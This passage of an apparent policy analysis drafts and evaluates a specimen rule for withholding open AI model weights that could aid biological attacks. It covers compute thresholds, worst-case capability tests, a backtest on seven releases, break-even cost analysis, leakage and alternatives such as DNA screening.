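Closed developers would probably gain from a restriction, but others would too. When Moonshot announced K3 in July, shares in Zhipu AI, the company behind GLM, fell 35%, and shares in MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, fell 17%. Futures tied to OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5% and 2%. Investors apparently thought K3 threatened other Chinese developers of open models most. Taboga warns that other news, including company earnings and the conflict between the United States and Iran, also moved prices that week. These price changes are even weaker evidence about the effects of openness, because K3's weights were not yet public and Moonshot could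 have sold the model without publishing them.

Taboga argues that open weights move profits from companies that sell models to those that sell chips, hosting and finished products. This fits the July letter, whose signers included Nvidia and Microsoft. But Nvidia's shares fell 17% in January 2025 after DeepSeek released the open model R1, because investors thought cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. Demand did not fall in the following 18 months.

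Companies on both sides of the dispute have evidence that would help determine the size of the losses. Closed developers know when they have cut prices to compete with an open model, and hosts know which models their customers used before switching to K3. A legislature could require these companies to share their records of this confidentially with whoever reviews the restriction.

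## A specimen rule and its evaluation

The rule below is an illustration, not a recommendation. A legislature could reasonably choose other numbers, and some parts of the draft fail the evaluation. The rule's only goal is to keep AI from helping small groups make pathogens, because such groups depend on downloadable models more than states do and defences against pathogens take years to prepare. The reason for each choice is in brackets.

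1. Goal. The rule is to reduce the yearly probability that a person or small group without state support uses a downloaded model in a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. (A rule this expensive can't pay for itself by preventing smaller attacks.)
2. Covered models. The rule covers any model trained with more than 10^24 operations, and any derivative to which its maker has added more than 10^23. (The strongest open models of 2025 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and ordinary fine-tuning takes far fewer than 10^23.)
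3. Trigger. An accredited laboratory removes the model's refusals, spends up to $1 million training it on biology and gives it a web browser. The model triggers the duty if it then does at least as well as the average PhD biologist on TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's test of finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, and also scores at least 5 points above the best model that anyone could download on 1 January that year. (The expert score leaves harmless models alone, and the yearly reference spares models that add little without letting small increases pile up.)
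4. Duty. The developer gives the laboratory the weights 60 days before publishing them, and the laboratory reports within 45 days. If the model triggers the duty, the developer may sell access to it but may not publish the weights while the result stands. The developer must also declare whether it trained the model on another company's outputs. (A developer can block misuse of a hosted model, and the declaration would help settle accusations of distillation.)
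5. Exemptions. Vetted researchers may study withheld weights at up to five secured sites. Developers with less than $50 million in yearly revenue are exempt from the rule. (Some safety research needs the weights, and small companies can't easily pay for a worst-case test.)
6. Enforcement. The rule applies to anyone who offers a model in the country. A national regulator can ask a court to stop a planned release, and a developer who publishes unlawfully pays a single penalty of three times the model's training cost. Hosting sites must remove the files within 24 hours of a notice. (A single penalty avoids arguments about how many days a release lasts.)
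7. Appeal. A judge hears the developer's appeal within 14 days, and the weights stay private until the judge decides. If somebody else publishes an equally capable model, the developer can apply for release and the regulator must answer within 14 days. (Publishing during an appeal would make its outcome irrelevant, and withholding a model achieves little once an equal is available.)
8. Review and expiry. A body separate from the regulator reviews the compute line and the test every 12 months and can move either in both directions. The rule expires after two years unless the legislature renews it, but weights already withheld stay private for another six months. (Supporters should have to produce evidence, and a missed vote should not release every withheld model overnight.)

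### Removing what serves another purpose

A provision belongs in the rule if it blocks a step between downloading the weights and carrying out an attack, or if it makes blocking such a step cheaper or fairer without creating another route to an attack. Two of the rule's provisions fail this test.

The declaration about other companies' outputs protects those companies. It adds nothing to the laboratory's test, which measures what a model can do, regardless of how it learned to do it. A legislature that wants to act against distillation can do so in a separate law.

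The exemption for small developers lowers the cost of the rule, but it lets dangerous models through. Z.AI's revenue was $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and had doubled every year since 2022. It would therefore have been about $26 million in 2023, which would have made the company exempt. By June 2026, Z.AI had published what was probably the most capable open model in the world. The government can instead help small developers by paying for the tests. Testing 40 covered models a year at $3 million each would cost $120 million a year.

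The research exemption also creates a small risk of leaks. If each of five sites has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5%. This risk seems acceptable because the exemption lets outsiders examine the models the rule treats as most dangerous, and the review will need those sites too. With the declaration and the revenue exemption removed, the rest of the rule is ready for the backtest.

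### Backtesting the rule on seven releases

A backtest applies the rule to models that developers have already published. This one uses seven releases from 2025 and 2026. Their names and countries are withheld at first, and the figures are rounded. "Missing" means that a search of public sources did not find the figure, although the developer may have it.

| Model | Training operations | Worst-case biology result | Covered? | Triggered? |
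|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^22 | Not needed | No | No |
| B | 3 × 10^24 | Missing | Yes | Unknown |
| C | 3 × 10^24 | Below experts | Yes | No |
| D | 3 × 10^24 | Missing | Yes | Unknown |
| E | Missing | Missing | Probably | Unknown |
| F | Over 10^24 | Missing | Yes | Unknown |
| G | Missing | Missing | Probably | Unknown |

The compute line works fairly well. Model A is the smallest in the family that *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes, with about 0.9 billion parameters and 5.6 trillion training tokens. Model B is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. Model C is gpt-oss-120b, for which OpenAI reports 2.1 million chip-hours. Model D is Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, whose base model has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens.

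F is Kimi K3, which can be classified without its token count. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives it 104 billion active parameters, so training it on more than 1.6 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 on nine times that many tokens. E and G are GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Z.AI's figures for the earlier GLM-5, 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens, come to about 7 × 10^24 operations, and the later models presumably took at least as many.

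A higher threshold would have done much worse. At the European threshold of 10^25, the rule would have missed R1, gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking, and would have covered K3 only if Moonshot had trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens. At the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26, Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, so the Act would very probably not have covered K3, the model whose announcement set off the July debate.

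But the lower line also covers modest projects. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model, part of a government programme, trained for about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, the training took around 3 × 10^24 operations. The developer would need a test before publishing the weights, although the leading laboratories use far more chips.

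The trigger fails the backtest because public evidence shows whether the duty would have applied for only one of the six covered models, gpt-oss. OpenAI's own study of gpt-oss provides the only public worst-case result in biology for any of these models. Experts still beat the fine-tuned model at finding mistakes in procedures, so the duty would not have applied. CAISI measured how readily GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions, but not whether its answers are right. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software, science and mathematics, and the British and American institutes tested K3 only on hacking.

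With the names restored, the one large model with the necessary result is American, and the five without it are Chinese. If the regulator treated a missing result as a failed one, the rule would block the five Chinese models and clear the American one, although nothing in the table shows that the Chinese models are more dangerous. The pattern comes from which developers publish test results. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for 3.6% of them, or about 31.

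The regulator can fix this before the rule takes effect by testing the leading open models itself. It has to test at least the best one anyway to set the reference score for 1 January. Testing all five would cost about $15 million at the assumed price.

### The same rule with a hacking test

There is far more public evidence on hacking, so we can see how the design works when the inputs are available. Suppose the trigger used ExploitBench, which tests models by having them attack 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software. A model would trigger the duty if it ran code of the attacker's choice in at least 10% of attempts and did so at least 5 percentage points more often than the best model available on 1 January.

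| Model | Published | Biology test | Hacking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 2026 | Publish at once | Publish at once |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Publish after test | Undecidable |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Undecidable | Probably publish after test |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Undecidable | Publish after test |
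| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Undecidable | Withhold |

UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 never got as far as running its own code on any of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.2 scored lower on the same test, so it probably never did either. GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%, by Anthropic's count. (That is ten attempts for each of 41 flaws, so Anthropic probably used the same set.)

These were not true worst-case tests, because nobody trained the models further for the task. The results also depend on who ran the tests. The strongest closed models succeeded on about half the flaws in the government tests, while Anthropic's Mythos succeeded in 14% of attempts in Anthropic's own tests. The models and settings may have differed, but a 10% threshold means little unless the rule also fixes the number of attempts and the computing budget.

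K3 would have passed, but if Moonshot had given the laboratory the weights when it announced the model on 16 July, it could not have published them before 14 September. By then, GLM-5.3 had overtaken K3. Z.AI and Moonshot both release new versions every few months, so the laboratory would be retesting constantly. Tse and colleagues suggest repeating only the affected parts of an evaluation when the training data, methods, tools or form of release change, which would shorten the queue.

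The rule would have required Z.AI to withhold GLM-5.3. If the rule were American, Z.AI, which is in Beijing, could have ignored it and published the weights on a Chinese site. Hugging Face would have had to remove the weights, which would have been somewhat inconvenient for Americans. Z.AI would have lost nothing in China unless the Chinese government objected.

The trigger may also cover the wrong models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to the security firm CrowdStrike. In AISI's simulated corporate network, DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than a second-tier closed model released seven months earlier, but a full attempt with it cost $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2. An attacker who can make 38 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with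 GLM-5.2 may not need the best model, and a rule that tests one attempt at a time would not account for this. Pathogens are different because each laboratory attempt takes weeks, which is another reason to use separate triggers for cyberattacks and pathogens.

### Break-even analysis

Nobody can estimate how many biological attacks the rule would prevent. Under the US Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4, the 2003 guidance that the Trump administration restored in 2025, an agency that can't quantify an important benefit should describe it, explain why it can't be quantified, and use break-even analysis to work out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the rule's cost. Britain's equivalent guidance, the Green Book, calls the result a switching value. The US Department of Homeland Security has used break-even analysis for rules against terrorism, including its 2016 rule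 on airport body scanners, because it couldn't know how many attacks a scanner would deter.

For a restriction on open release, the condition is

Δp × H × (1 − λ) ≥ C

where Δp is the cut in the yearly probability of an attack if nothing leaks, H is the harm an attack does, λ is leakage, and C is the yearly cost. With a cost of $2 billion, a harm of $50 billion and leakage of 50%,

Δp ≥ 2 / (50 × 0.5) = 0.08

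The rule must cut the yearly probability by 8 percentage points before accounting for leakage, or 4 points after. If each avoided death is valued at $13 million, close to the figure American agencies use, $50 billion corresponds to about 3,800 deaths.

Eight percentage points is a large reduction. A rule can't lower a probability below zero, so someone who thinks such an attack has a 3% chance in a given year must conclude that the rule fails on these numbers, even if it works perfectly on every developer it reaches.

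The result changes when each input varies while the others stay the same:

| Input | Favourable value | Required cut | Unfavourable value | Required cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $0.5 billion | 2 points | $4 billion | 16 points |
| Leakage | 10% | 4.4 points | 90% | 40 points |
| Harm | $1.3 trillion | 0.3 points | $1 billion | 400 points |

The result depends mostly on the assumed harm, which changes it 1,300-fold across its range, while cost and leakage each change it about eight- or ninefold. The harm value least favourable to the rule is the FRONTIER Act's minimum for property damage. A rule costing $2 billion a year would have to prevent two attacks of that size every year to recover its cost. If it lost half of its effect to leakage, it would have to be strong enough to prevent four without leakage. The most favourable value is an epidemic that kills 100,000 people.

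In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic on that scale (more than 100,000 deaths) at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. To break even, the rule would have to remove about a quarter of that 1.2-point increase before leakage, which is conceivable. If it removed the whole increase before leakage, it would break even with leakage as high as 87%. But the experts were asked about AI in general, and if open models account for only half of the increase, leakage would have to stay below about 74%.

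Two people could agree on the example's average of $50 billion per attack and still disagree about whether the rule is meant to prevent many moderate attacks or one enormous one. Suppose that 99 attacks in 100 would cost $5 billion each and one would cost $5 trillion. The average is about $55 billion, close to the example's figure, and nine-tenths of it comes from the single worst case. Someone concerned with the enormous attack should care much less about a screening test that catches typical amateurs, and much more about the few people who might start a pandemic.

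The cost is the least troublesome input. The earlier estimate, based on the OpenRouter figures, was that losing every open model would cost between $1.2 billion and $4.1 billion a year, so $2 billion is probably too high for a rule that withholds only a few. Much of the cost also arises only when a model triggers the duty. Until then, the country bears the expense of the tests and the losses from a 60-day delay.

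### How much would leak

High leakage can be enough to defeat the rule, though low leakage is not enough to justify it. At 100% leakage, the required cut is infinite, however severe the harm. NTIA warned in 2024 that if other countries able to build such models do not restrict them, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) makes the same objection to an American ban on Chinese models, which people in other countries could still download. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

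An estimate of 50% for a purely American rule would have been very optimistic in July 2026, because the leading open models were Chinese. It has since become easier to defend. Ding and Anderson report that in October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Language models judged "world-leading" could also face limits on deployment abroad. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models.

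Most of this concerns hacking, and a model with weaker hacking skills may know just as much virology. The export ban is also only a draft. For a rule about pathogens, the most useful change would be an agreement between the United States and China to apply the same biology test, because it would bind the developers most likely to publish first. Without that agreement, analysts should probably calculate the result at both 50% and 90% and report that 90% requires a cut five times as large.

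### Comparison with the alternatives

A rule that breaks even may still be a poor use of money if spending the same amount on something else would achieve more. The costs here are invented, except where they are calculated from other figures, and the harm is $50 billion throughout.

| Option | Yearly cost | Leakage | Required cut before leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specimen rule | $2 billion | 50% | 8 points |
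| Twelve-month wait | $1 billion | 50% | 4 points |
| Spending on defences | $2 billion | 0% | 4 points |
| Testing alone | $120 million | 0% | 0.24 points |
| No rule | None | – | None |

Testing alone keeps the first three clauses and the laboratory's report but lets the developer publish whatever the result. It has the lowest bar of the four options that cost anything, but a test doesn't stop an attack unless somebody acts on the result. Z.AI did act before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. An equivalent is harder to think of in biology, where a hospital warned that a model can help amateurs still wouldn't know what to fix. NTIA also cautioned that badly run monitoring could use up public money without reducing the risks much.

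A waiting period has smaller drawbacks than indefinite withholding. It suits harms that defenders can deal with in a year, but a year is unlikely to be enough to prepare for a new pathogen. The time gained depends on how soon open models would have caught up anyway. AISI found that open models lagged in hacking by 6 to 10 months if released during most of 2025, and by 4 to 7 months if released in 2026. With full compliance, a 12-month wait would have gained 2 to 6 months under the older lag and 5 to 8 months under the newer one. But GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview and nearly matched it in Anthropic's tests, so a wait that bound only American developers would have gained nothing in that case.

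Money spent on defences doesn't leak in the same way. A supplier that screens DNA orders can stop an attacker whether he used an American model, a Chinese one or a library. To match defences that cost the same, a restriction has to be 1 / (1 − λ) times as effective before leakage, which means twice as effective at 50% leakage and ten times at 90%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts thought that compulsory DNA screening together with safeguards on AI models could lower the 1.5% risk to about 0.4%, though that figure doesn't separate their effects. But an attacker may find a supplier that doesn't screen, and governments tend to cut spending on preparation when nothing has happened for a few years.

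Developers may withhold a model's weights even when no rule requires it. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that allows it to withhold the weights of risky models. According to *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, a report in the Russian newspaper AiF, the company will test each model without its protective filters for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, manipulation, and loss of control. It may publish a model weaker than the best open ones. A model level with the best open ones needs extra checks and the approval of an ethics committee. If a model matches the world's leading models in a dangerous field, its open release may be stopped unless the company has documented a margin of safety.

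This resembles the specimen rule in using a worst-case test and a comparison with available models, and it costs the public nothing. But DeepSeek judges its own results and could change its position again without penalty. In July its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that even the most powerful models would be open, and the company reversed that position within five months.

On these numbers, the specimen rule is hard to defend as the first thing to spend $2 billion a year on, because defences would have to achieve only half as much. But the rule works like testing alone until a model triggers the duty, an advantage the table doesn't show. A legislature that adopted only testing would have to pass another law after the first alarming result, and the developer could publish the weights in the meantime. If it adopted the whole rule instead, it could pay for the tests and spend the rest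 of the $2 billion on defences for as long as no model triggers the duty.

### What would count as success after two years

The legislature should publish its criteria before the rule takes effect, so that neither side can choose them after seeing the results. A count of attacks won't do, because two quiet years are likely with or without the rule. These measures follow earlier links in the chain:

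| Measure | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Time until anyone can download an equal of a withheld model | Over 12 months for at least half | Under 3 months for at least half |
| Novices' success at harmless laboratory tasks, with a withheld model compared with the best downloadable one | At least 10 percentage points higher | No higher |
| Covered models tested within 45 days | At least 90% | Under 70% |
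| Cleared models that a second laboratory finds to be over the line | None | One or more |
| Yearly cost | Under $2 billion | Over $4 billion |

The rule succeeds only if it meets all five criteria for success, and it fails if it meets any criterion for failure. The time limit in the first row should apply only to models withheld during the first year, since the others will not have been private for long enough. Developers submit a model only when they want to publish it, so weights that a company would have kept private anyway won't count in the rule's favor.

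The comparison between novices matters most because it shows whether withholding a model kept anything useful from them. Researchers could run it at the secured sites, using harmless organisms and volunteers with no laboratory training. If 10% of novices succeed with the best downloadable model and 20% with the withheld one, a trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial might detect no difference even though the model helps, and opponents would then treat a badly designed experiment as evidence against the rule.

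Quite possibly, no model will trigger the duty in two years. The first two rows would then be empty, and the rule would have neither succeeded nor failed. The legislature would know that testing alone would have produced the same result so far, and could renew the tests with or without the power to withhold. If some models trigger the duty but the results fall between the two columns, the rule should expire on schedule, since its supporters will have had two years to show that it works.
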